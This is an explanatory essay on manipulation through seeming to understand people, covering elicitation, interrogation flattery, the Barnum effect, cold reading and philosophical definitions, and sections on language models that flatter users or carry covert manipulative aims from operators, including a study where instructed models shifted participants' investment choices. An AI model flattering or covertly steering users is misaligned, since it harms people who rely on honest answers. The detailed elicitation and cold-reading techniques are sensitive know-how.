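# Manipulation through apparent understanding of the mind: confessions, psychological needs and AI persuasion

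## How seeming to understand someone gives influence over them

People sometimes confess to crimes, reveal secrets or hand over money because the person they are talking to seems to know their mind. Supposed psychics, police interrogators, spy recruiters and fraudsters have all used this impression, and researchers now study whether chatbots produce it too. Such influence is manipulation when it works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins.

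Apparent understanding is a listener's impression that the speaker knows their mind. Accurate understanding means the speaker has correct beliefs about that particular listener's traits, feelings or aims. A speaker can have either without the other, so it is not obvious whether a manipulator's power comes from knowing the target or from the target's feeling of being understood. It might also come from something else, such as a good argument or the target's fear.

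*Toward understanding understanding* (Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer, 2017), a review of research on close relationships, concluded that people's sense of being understood is only modestly related to how well others actually understand them. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* cites earlier work in which partners' beliefs about how well they knew each other predicted their satisfaction better than their actual knowledge did. This research concerns couples and friends, who mostly mean each other well, but if people misjudge how well a partner of many years understands them, they have even less evidence for judging a stranger.

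### From a remark to a request

One route from apparent understanding to influence runs through six steps:

1. The speaker claims or shows insight into the listener.
2. The listener feels understood.
3. The listener's trust in the speaker rises.
4. The listener discloses something private.
5. The disclosure gives the speaker real knowledge of the listener.
6. The speaker uses that knowledge to steer what the listener believes or does.

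Suppose an office worker, Ruth, meets a man named Martin at a trade fair. After ten minutes he tells her, "People underestimate you." Ruth is pleased and a little startled. She agrees, and tells him that her manager presented her costings to the board as his own work, then gave the promotion she had expected to somebody else. Martin listens, asks how she took it and agrees that it was unfair. They keep in touch. A month later he mentions a firm that would value her properly. He asks for the confidential costings file so that he can show the firm what she can do, and she sends it.

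Martin's opening remark required no accurate understanding of Ruth. He could have said it to almost anyone at the fair, since most people can remember being underrated. (Psychologists call the tendency to accept a general description as an accurate portrait of oneself the Barnum effect.) Ruth felt understood and came to trust him, although he knew nothing about her yet beyond what he could see. Martin then learned from her reply that she had a grievance, whom it was against and which piece of work it concerned, and he used all of this in his request. He may not have needed to, since a likeable acquaintance who had learned nothing might have got the file simply by asking. Because the story is invented, it can't show whether tailoring the request made a difference. That would take an experiment comparing tailored requests with untailored ones.

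Disclosure is telling someone something private about oneself, as Ruth did when she described her grievance. A confession is an admission of having done something wrong, usually a crime, and it may be true or false. Compliance is doing what someone asks, with or without believing in it. Ruth's actions would still have been compliance if she had privately doubted that the firm existed. Social engineering is obtaining information, access or money by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. The need for recognition is the wish to be valued by others, and Martin's remark offered Ruth recognition. The need for attention is the wish to be noticed and responded to, and his patient listening gave her attention. The need for importance is the wish to matter, and the request for the file suggested that her work was important enough for another firm to want to see it.

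Security agencies warn their staff about people like Martin. The FBI brochure *Elicitation Techniques* describes elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available, without letting the other person suspect that the collector wants particular facts. It says an elicitor can exploit people's desire to feel appreciated and to contribute to something important. Techniques include flattery, pretending to share knowledge or associations with the target, and listening patiently while validating the target's feelings. In one example, a stranger at a public function complains about his job and asks about job satisfaction at the listener's company. He may be looking for a disgruntled employee, and he may be hiding that he already knows exactly what the listener does, whereas Martin pretended to have knowledge he lacked. The brochure offers practical advice but no figures on how often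 these techniques succeed.

People can claim to understand someone without showing any knowledge of them. *Benefits of Complimenting a Suspect During the Interrogation*, from Reid, a US company that trains interrogators, includes a script in which the investigator tells a suspect that his colleagues think badly of her because "they don't know you the way I do."

The evidence that each of the middle steps leads to the next comes mainly from research on intimacy. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that closeness grows when one person discloses something and perceives the other's reply as responsive. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch* illustrates their model with a woman who tells her partner about a stressor at work. How intimate the exchange seems to her depends on whether she feels understood, validated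 and cared for. In this model the disclosure comes before the responsive reply. Martin spoke first, with a remark that invited the disclosure, and after that disclosures and responsive replies could reinforce each other.

*Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) analyses a closely related experience. It proposes that people feel heard when they can say what they want to say, perceive attention, empathy and respect in the listener, and sense common ground with them. Because this feeling depends on how the speaker perceives the listener, a skilled pretender could produce it. The paper uses surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American adults to develop and test a scale for the feeling, and scores on it predicted how people intended to behave in conversations. Stating an intention in a survey is different from telling a stranger a secret, so the findings make it plausible that feeling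 understood leads to disclosure but don't measure that link in a case like Ruth's.

There is firmer evidence that disclosure leads to real knowledge of a person. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people read others more accurately when they try to imagine themselves in the other person's place. Participants judged emotions from faces, told fake smiles from real ones, spotted lies and predicted their spouses' preferences. About two thirds of the people surveyed beforehand expected the exercise to help, but if anything it reduced accuracy, and it sometimes raised confidence. In a final experiment, participants became more accurate when they learned the other person's view by talking with them. A manipulator therefore learns more by getting a stranger to talk than by thinking hard about them. People also disclose a great deal. *The Role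 of Relational Entitlement, Self-Disclosure and Perceived Partner Responsiveness* explains that disclosure in research on couples covers thoughts, needs, past events and plans for the future, any of which could help someone frame a request.

The sequence is not sinister in itself. Good doctors and old friends also make people feel understood, learn private things as a result and use what they learn to give advice. Martin differed from them in his aims and methods.

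### Language models and the people who instruct them

A language model is an AI system that produces text. Developers train it on text, using software that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to better predict how a passage continues. They then usually train it further on human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the training rewards the kinds they prefer. In a chatbot, the model receives the conversation so far as text and generates the next reply. A user who types out a quarrel with a sister has therefore given the model usable information, much as Ruth gave it to Martin. A reply such as "that sounds exhausting" may make the user feel understood, whatever is going on inside the model.

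A language model rarely takes instructions only from the user. A company that builds a product on the model, known as the operator, can add its own text before the conversation, called the system prompt, which users ordinarily do not see. The system prompt may simply tell the model to answer only questions about train times. It may also give the model a covert aim, such as steering customers towards whichever fund earns the operator the highest fee. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes three parties that the model should take into account: Anthropic itself, operators and end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command running from OpenAI through developers to users.

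A person who intends to manipulate someone can use an AI to do it. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a warm, flattering message and send it to a victim, who may never deal with the model directly. An operator might instead write a covert aim into the system prompt of a model that talks to users.

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody intended. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, training on their preferences will reward flattery. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) separate malicious uses of AI from such unintended effects, and warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. The two problems need different remedies, because catching fraudsters does not correct a fault in training. Developers do not fully control the result of training. Anthropic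 acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character it wants its model to have, that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

Researchers differ on when to count the model, rather than the person using it, as the manipulator. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats the model as the manipulator whenever it converses with the target, even though the experimenters gave it a covert goal in the system prompt. The study excludes cases in which people use a model to write material for their own campaigns.

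### Reading the measurements

Suppose 100 people discuss a question with a chatbot and 40 of them change their minds. Some would have changed their minds anyway, so experimenters add a control group that goes through the same procedure without the chatbot. They assign people at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in whether people used the chatbot. If 20 of 100 people in the control group change their minds, the chatbot made a difference of 20 percentage points.

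In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The results therefore show what a conversation with the model added beyond slanted reading material, which may be less than the conversation's effect compared with nothing at all.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a difference. Odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who did not. With the chatbot they are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and in the control group they are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference. People who used the chatbot were twice as likely to change their minds, not 2.7 times as likely, since 40% is twice 20%. This simpler figure is called the risk ratio.

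In the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants divided an imaginary sum between two funds. The researchers counted a switch when someone moved the larger share to the fund that the model or the cards favoured, for example by going from 70% in the risky fund to 40%. Among participants who started with the larger share in the other fund, 327 of 502 (65%) switched after talking to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, against 153 of 435 (35%) who read the cards. This makes a switch a little under twice as likely with the model. The odds ratio is (327/175) ÷ (153/282), or 3.44. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 4.51, roughly the range of values that fit the data. An interval that included 1 would leave open that there was no difference.

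The gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio widens as the outcome becomes more common. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) advise caution when more than about 10% of people experience the outcome. In their hypothetical drug trial, 85% of treated patients survive, compared with 70% on placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, although treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

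| Comparison | Treated group | Control group | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, common outcome | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Invented, rare outcome | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, switching funds | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Knol and colleagues, hypothetical drug | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The two invented rows have the same risk ratio, but the treatment changes the outcome for 20 people in a hundred in one row and one person in the other. A ratio without the underlying percentages can make a small effect look large.

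Persuasion studies use percentage points for two different measures. Some count the people who change sides, while others ask everyone to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average change. If average agreement among ten people rises by 10 points, each of them may have moved by 10, or one may have moved by 100 while the rest did not move. Many of the persuasion results that Bengio and colleagues collect are average changes in agreement, so an effect of 10 points does not necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides.

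Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may not have caused this, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to a type of system prompt but did not assign the appeals, which arose during each conversation. The model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

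An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 participants are stubborn, with a 10% chance of changing their minds, and 50 are open, with a 50% chance. Appeals to fear have no effect on anybody, but the model uses them on 40 of the stubborn participants and only 10 of the open ones. Of the 50 people who receive an appeal to fear, 9 change their minds (4 stubborn and 5 open), or 18%. Of the 50 who don't, 21 do (1 stubborn and 20 open), or 42%. The appeals seem to make people less likely to change their minds, although they have no effect. A useless tactic can likewise look powerful if the model uses it mostly on people who are already changing their minds. To find out whether a tactic works, experimenters have to choose at random which participants receive it.

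## When influence counts as manipulation

Martin manipulated Ruth by almost any definition, because he hid his real reason for wanting her costings. Philosophers disagree more about cases in which the influencer tells no lies, the person influenced ends up better off, or the influence comes from software that may have no intentions.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she points out that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn them more commission, she is using rational persuasion, because she openly gives her staff a reason and leaves the decision to them. Offering overtime pay is persuasion too, because they can weigh the money and refuse it. If she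 threatens to sack anyone who goes home on time, she is coercing them, because she leaves them no acceptable alternative, though they still understand their situation and could explain afterwards why they gave in. If she makes the threat without the power to carry it out, she is deceiving them about their options, and Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation.

People can also manipulate each other without saying anything false. During a disagreement, someone might casually mention an unrelated matter that their partner still feels guilty about, to wear the partner down. For this reason, Susser and colleagues treat deception as one tool of manipulation among several.

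A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging customers, and so is a surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By that definition a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain view and doesn't exploit any such weakness. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put one figure first, so some influence is unavoidable. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle replies with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't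 entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The influencer intends it to stay hidden, and the person is either unaware of it or can't easily become aware of it because the influencer has undermined assumptions that people can usually rely on. In their example, friends parade martinis in front of someone who loves them but shouldn't drink. She knows what they are doing, so if she gives in, the choice is still her own. In another version, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink, because she doesn't know that they planned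 it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people often manipulate others openly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he does not hide his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. They argue that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that she acted on a bad reason if she could. That is hard to accept, since he plainly exploited her addiction to get what he wanted.

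Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride is a manipulator would depend on whether the buyer saw through him. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection. They use "manipulation" only for attempts that succeed, but call a method a manipulative practice if a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation.

Klenk himself defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for it. A parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables may care about the child's health, and the child does have a reason to eat them. The trick is still manipulative on this definition, because the parent did not choose it to show the child that reason. Klenk suspects that such manipulation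 is often permissible, and he defines the word without assuming that manipulation is wrong.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, focused instead on the state of mind that a manipulator tries to produce. He proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. Nagging is harder to fit into this account, because a teenager who nags for a phone needn't cause any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover influence that works by inducing any kind of mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who gives in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea makes that mistake.

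Other philosophers emphasise pressure or weakness. According to Harrison's (2015) review of the collection *Manipulation*, Allen Wood thinks coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, whereas manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. A doctor applies this kind of pressure when he lets a patient see that he will be upset if they refuse a drug.

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, suggests that manipulators make people succumb to a weakness, a trait that tends to lead them away from Noggle's ideals in ways that don't usually serve their interests. In her main example, which she stresses is fictional, Vice President Dick Cheney tells George W. Bush that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions others lack the courage to make. Bush is insecure and needs to see himself as tough, so he approves policies he had doubts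 about. In another version, an adviser tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected, which he wants. Barnhill considers Cheney a manipulator, but not the adviser.

Barnhill's examples also show that a manipulator doesn't need to understand a particular person accurately. Cheney tailors his flattery to Bush, but Barnhill also counts it as manipulation when a house seller bakes cookies before a viewing, which relies on a response that most people share. Susser and colleagues likewise count hidden influence as manipulation even if it is the same for everybody, though they expect closely targeted influence to be more effective and worry about it more.

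Two books published in 2025 address whether manipulation can be defined precisely, and whether it needs to be. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that manipulation compromises people's freedom and agency and threatens their well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition would be enough to support a legal right against some forms of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of the other book, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and treats it as a matter of degree. Influence comes closer to the clearest cases of manipulation the more it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or has effects the person doesn't want, though no single feature is essential. The metaphor of operating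 a person like a machine links the cases. He also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, because it often eases social friction.

### Four test cases

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same examples:

- **The therapist.** A therapist notices that her patient starts quarrels whenever he expects someone to leave him. She tells him so, he recognises the pattern, and he stops.
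- **The sincere flatterer.** A woman tells her colleague Tom that he is the best writer in the office, then asks him to write her report. She believes what she says, and she says it because she expects it to work.
- **The detective.** A detective despises a suspect who did commit a robbery, but tells him that anyone in his position might have done the same. The suspect confesses.
- **The chatbot.** A chatbot praises a user's weak business plan because people gave higher ratings to flattering answers during its training. The user goes ahead with the plan.

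| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to revealing reasons | Pressure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | No | No | No | No |
| Sincere flatterer | No, if Tom sees what the praise is for | No, if the praise is true and keeps its proper weight | Yes | Only if she plays on a weakness for praise |
| Detective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | The effect fits, but there was no attempt | Yes | Disputed |

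The therapist understands her patient accurately and influences him by sharing that understanding, which he can check against his own memories. The hidden-influence account doesn't condemn her if he knows what the sessions are for, even though patients rarely know why a therapist phrases things as she does. Susser and colleagues argue similarly that smokers don't need to know the psychology behind graphic warnings on cigarette packets, as long as they can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. On Klenk's stricter account, the therapist's warmth towards her patient is manipulative if she shows it only because it keeps people coming back.

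The accounts disagree about the flatterer. Tom's belief that he writes well is true, and his pride in it is fitting, so on Noggle's account she manipulates him only if she gets him to give the compliment too much weight. On Klenk's account she does manipulate him, because she chose the praise for its effect and would have used it even if it had given him no reason to write the report. This seems harsh, since she meant the praise, but Tom might resent how she chose it if he found out. On Barnhill's account, the answer depends on what Tom is like. If he is insecure and can't refuse anyone who admires him, the flatterer resembles Cheney.

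All four accounts count the detective as a manipulator. The suspect knows that the detective wants a confession but not that the sympathy is false, just as the dealership staff knew that their manager was pressing them but not that her threat was empty. The suspect's guilt doesn't change whether he is manipulated, although it may affect whether the detective acts wrongly. Noggle discusses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some philosophers would say that manipulation always counts morally against an act, even when saving lives outweighs it. Others would say that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in such a case. On the first view, but not the second, the interrogator has a moral reason to prefer an honest method that would work equally well.

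### When nobody intends it

The chatbot's developers may never have wanted it to flatter anyone. Susser and colleagues require the influencer to intend the influence to be hidden, so on their account unintended flattery is not manipulation. If an operator had secretly instructed the model to flatter customers into spending more, the operator would be the manipulator. Noggle's original definition doesn't fit unintended flattery either, because it requires an attempt to lead someone astray. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes that definition as centred on the influencer. Yet the user ends up with the sort of false belief that Noggle had in mind. Wood's account applies more easily, because it defines manipulation by what it does to the victim and doesn't require a manipulator. Harrison objects that a manipulator's victim suffers a loss of dignity that an impersonal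 force doesn't inflict.

People don't always know when they are manipulating someone. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to do this because the presents make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how she gets them to do it. These arguments weaken the requirement of intention but don't remove it, because Joan and the reckless manipulator both have aims. It is uncertain whether a language model has aims in the same sense.

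Noggle sets out several ways to deal with such systems. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and accept that software doesn't manipulate. One could also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or hold its designers responsible for taking too little care to prevent manipulation.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces intention with function. His example is the YouTube system that recommends what to watch next, which has the function of keeping people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video, but nothing about how it selects videos is explained by the aim of showing that person a reason to watch them. He therefore counts its influence as manipulative, whatever its designers intended. (He also now writes of "indifference" where he used to write of "carelessness", because people took the older word to mean that manipulators are lazy, when many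 of them plan with great care.)

On this view, the chatbot manipulates its user if it praises the plan because such praise earned high ratings in training, and not because of the plan's merits. But training on ratings also helps explain the chatbot's good answers, since people tend to reward clear explanations too. If everything the model produced counted as manipulative, the word would be of little use, and Klenk acknowledges the danger of making the category too broad for generative AI. One way to narrow it would be to give the chatbot strong and weak business plans and compare its replies. If it praised them equally, its praise would not depend on whether the user had good reason to go ahead.

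Micah Carroll and colleagues took a related approach in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They identified four factors on which definitions of AI manipulation depend: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They proposed calling a system manipulative if it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. Because the definition says "as if", researchers can study behaviour without settling whether the system has a mind. Training gave the flattering chatbot an incentive, but a single compliment can't show whether it acts as if it intended to change the user's beliefs. It would be stronger evidence if the chatbot tried other ways of pleasing the user when praise failed.

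### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation, process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in the way the influence works. In their view, manipulation always does some process harm because it subverts a person's ability to reason and decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for that person. The chatbot's user suffers outcome harm if he or she puts savings into a weak business plan. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) similarly distinguish the economic damage that online manipulation can cause from what they regard as the deeper harm to autonomy.

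One kind of harm can occur without the other. Greenspan discusses the scene where Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so that his friends will beg to do it for him and even give him their belongings for a turn. He tricks them, but they have a pleasant enough afternoon.

Researchers have to measure process harm and outcome harm separately. Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative tactics as an imperfect proxy for the first, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as an imperfect proxy for the second. A change of belief may be harmless or even beneficial, and researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm in order to study it. Laws tend to focus on outcomes, but developers can observe a model's tactics in testing before release, long before anyone knows how those tactics affect users.

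*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative tactics are a poor guide to how far people's beliefs move. In the study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice on matters such as loneliness or investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user depend on it, or beneficial. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the scores did not correlate with the changes in belief.

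### Steering people through their need for recognition

Barnhill describes a patient who stubbornly refuses heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. The patient is better off, but Barnhill still classes this as manipulation. One can argue as follows that the nurse has also wronged him:

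1. People need others to value and notice them, and this makes them vulnerable, because they can't simply decide not to care.
2. Someone who offers recognition to steer a person, without regard to whether it reveals a reason for the choice, takes advantage of that vulnerability.
3. Taking advantage of it in this way makes the person's own decision-making an instrument of somebody else's plan.
4. Using a person's decision-making as an instrument wrongs them, whatever the result.
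5. Therefore, someone who steers a person in this way wrongs them, even if they benefit.

Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, supports the early steps. He defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and says that we think it shameful to do this and degrading to suffer it. But he denies that exploitation is wrong by definition, so the fourth premise needs its own defence. Massimo Renzo provides one by arguing that manipulators turn a person's capacity to act on reasons to their own ends. He thinks this is true even of well-meaning manipulators, who impose on people the end of doing what is good for them. Reactions to government nudges suggest the same, since showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongs them. "Wrongs" here need only mean that there is some reason against the act, so the nurse may still have done the right thing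 on balance.

The argument doesn't condemn friends and teachers for meeting people's need for recognition. A teacher who praises a good paragraph because it is good shows the pupil what to do again and gives the pupil a reason to do it. The second premise applies only when the teacher would have said the same about a bad paragraph to keep the pupil quiet. Cohen's examples are harder to reconcile with the argument. He thinks that soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly is manipulation, but that there is nothing wrong with it. It would be odd to say that a host wrongs a nervous guest by putting him at ease. Baron's view that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations defeat, handles such cases better than the fourth premise as it stands.

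Sophie Gibert rejects that premise more directly. She argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that a manipulator does wrong only by infringing some other right. On her view, critics of the nurse would have to name the right the nurse infringed, such as a patient's right to decide about treatment without interference. Defenders of the argument can reply that Gibert herself has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, without inventing rights for the purpose.

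The patient might also say afterwards that he is glad the nurse did it. That shows he likes the result, but he could still wish she had reasoned with him. Agreement in advance matters more. If he had asked her to tease him into taking his pills, she would be carrying out his plan rather than imposing her own, and the third premise would no longer apply. The same goes for someone who asks a chatbot to cheer them on while they train for a race. But the user with the business plan wanted to know whether it was any good, and never agreed to encouragement instead of an answer.

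## Why a general description can feel like insight

Psychologists have studied remarks like Martin's "People underestimate you" since the 1940s. Bertram Forer, a US clinical psychologist, ran the best-known experiment and described it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Clinicians at the time sometimes checked a personality test by asking clients whether the results sounded right. Forer had also met a night-club graphologist, who claimed to read character from handwriting and cited his customers' agreement as proof that the method was scientific. Forer thought people would agree with almost any description if it was general enough, and he demonstrated this on his introductory psychology class.

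### One profile for 39 students

The students filled in a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, Forer gave each of the 39 a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Apart from the names, the sketches were identical. Each had 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. The first was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Others described the reader as self-critical, as having plenty of unused capacity, and as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

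Before revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26. Sixteen students gave it a 5, and only five rated it below 4. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2. More students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves (38) than accepted the line about being liked and admired (28). Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every student raised a hand, and the class laughed.

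The students also gave the questionnaire an average rating of 4.31, and their ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. One student who accepted only five statements gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that modest agreement was enough to make people accept the whole sketch, and that they then extended their approval to the test behind it. Similarly, one apt remark from Martin may have led Ruth to trust him about other things.

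Forer's explanation was that people share nearly all psychological traits and differ mainly in degree. Most people are insecure at times, so telling someone they are insecure is uninformative without saying how insecure they are compared with others. Dickson and Kelly's (1985) review of the research, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, adds that people needn't be gullible to accept such statements. Many of the statements are true, and someone with no other profile to compare them with has little reason to reject them. The same people would be much less likely to accept a specific falsehood, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey.

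### Labels, flattery and authority

Forer's experiment can't show what made the sketch convincing, because every student received the same one in the same way. Dickson and Kelly review later experiments that varied one feature at a time. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told some people that a general description was specifically for them, and told others that it was true of people in general. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later studies found the same, though two found no significant difference.

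When researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions of a profile, people usually accepted the favourable one more readily. But more people are well liked than disliked, so the favourable version may be true more often, and the results don't establish that people accepted it because it was flattering. Snyder and Shenkel pointed out this difficulty in 1976. To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers would have to compare pleasant and unpleasant statements that are true of equally many people.

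The evidence that an authoritative source makes a profile more convincing is weaker. In a 1974 experiment by Snyder, people rated the same profile an average of 4.54 when they thought it came from a projective test (which asks people to interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots), 4.36 when they thought it came from an interview, and 4.22 when they thought it came from an objective personality test. Most other studies found no significant difference between types of test. In one of them, even a satirical test averaged 3.84, compared with 4.06 for a valid one, though only 29 people took part. These studies varied the test rather than the person delivering the results, so a confident expert might still be more persuasive than a hesitant one.

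People can notice that a description is general if asked. Harris and Greene found in 1984 that people rated a vague profile as more accurate than genuine results from a personality inventory, but also as less specific to them. A vague profile is more likely to seem accurate because it contains little that could be wrong.

Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin repeated Forer's demonstration with 2,269 psychology students in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (published online in 2024 and in print in 2025). The students took a fake online test before their first course on psychological measurement. About 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* gives the average rating as 3.59 out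 of 5. Forer's students gave his questionnaire a higher average, 4.31, but the tests and settings differed too much to conclude that students have become more sceptical.

### Fifteen hits without any knowledge

Suppose a fortune-teller makes 20 statements to a stranger, each true of 75% of people. On average, 15 will be correct, even though the fortune-teller knows nothing about the stranger. If the truth of one statement doesn't affect the chance that another is true, about four in five strangers will count between 13 and 17 correct statements, and only about one in 25 will count fewer than 12. The 75% figure is realistic, since Forer's students accepted 78% of his statements.

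A client may be impressed when a fortune-teller makes 15 true statements about her, because she expected a stranger to get almost everything wrong. But anyone could have got 15 right by reading out the same list. If an old friend made 20 statements that were each true of only 10% of people, about two would be right by luck. Getting eight right would be much better evidence of knowledge than the fortune-teller's 15.

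Forgetting the misses makes the reading seem even more accurate. If the client remembers all 15 hits but only one of the five misses, she may tell her friends that the fortune-teller was right 94% of the time.

### How a cold reading works

A skilled cold reader appears to know a stranger by making likely guesses, observing the stranger and using their reactions. The psychologist Ray Hyman, who read palms in his teens to earn money, explained the method in *Cold Reading* (1977).

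The reader begins by speaking modestly of his talents and telling the client that the reading depends on her cooperation. He warns her that his words may not convey exactly what he means, so she should interpret them in terms of her own life. Hyman considered this the most important advice. The client searches her memory for something that fits, and if she finds nothing, the failure seems to be hers. Afterwards she is likely to remember the event she thought of and believe the reader mentioned it.

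The reader then makes likely guesses. Most people who consult him are worried about love, money or health, and a client's age, clothes, hands and way of speaking help him guess which. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a woman of around 30 who visited a character reader in the 1930s. She wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes made for people with foot trouble. The reader inferred that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He correctly guessed that another man had proposed to her and that she felt guilty about marrying again so soon, and he told her to go ahead. A single anecdote can't show how often such guesses succeed, but this reader did gain some accurate understanding of his client from looking at her.

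The reader watches how the client reacts to each general topic as he talks, and drops the topics that don't interest her. A palm reader can also say that there isn't time to examine the whole hand, and ask whether to start with the line for love, the line for work and money, or the line for health. He learns what is on her mind from her answer.

By this stage the client often feels understood, and she may explain her problem in detail. The reader listens, waits a while, then presents what she told him as his own discovery. According to Hyman, clients leave without realising that they supplied the information themselves. Like Ruth with Martin, they have given the reader accurate knowledge that he lacked at the start.

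A cold reader passes over his wrong guesses. *Cold Reading, Talking to the Dead*, an SMU course page, describes an exercise in which students watched a medium and recorded correct guesses, wrong guesses and questions in separate columns. By the end, the columns for wrong guesses and questions were full. Viewers who aren't keeping count can easily miss how often a medium is wrong, or how much of a reading consists of questions.

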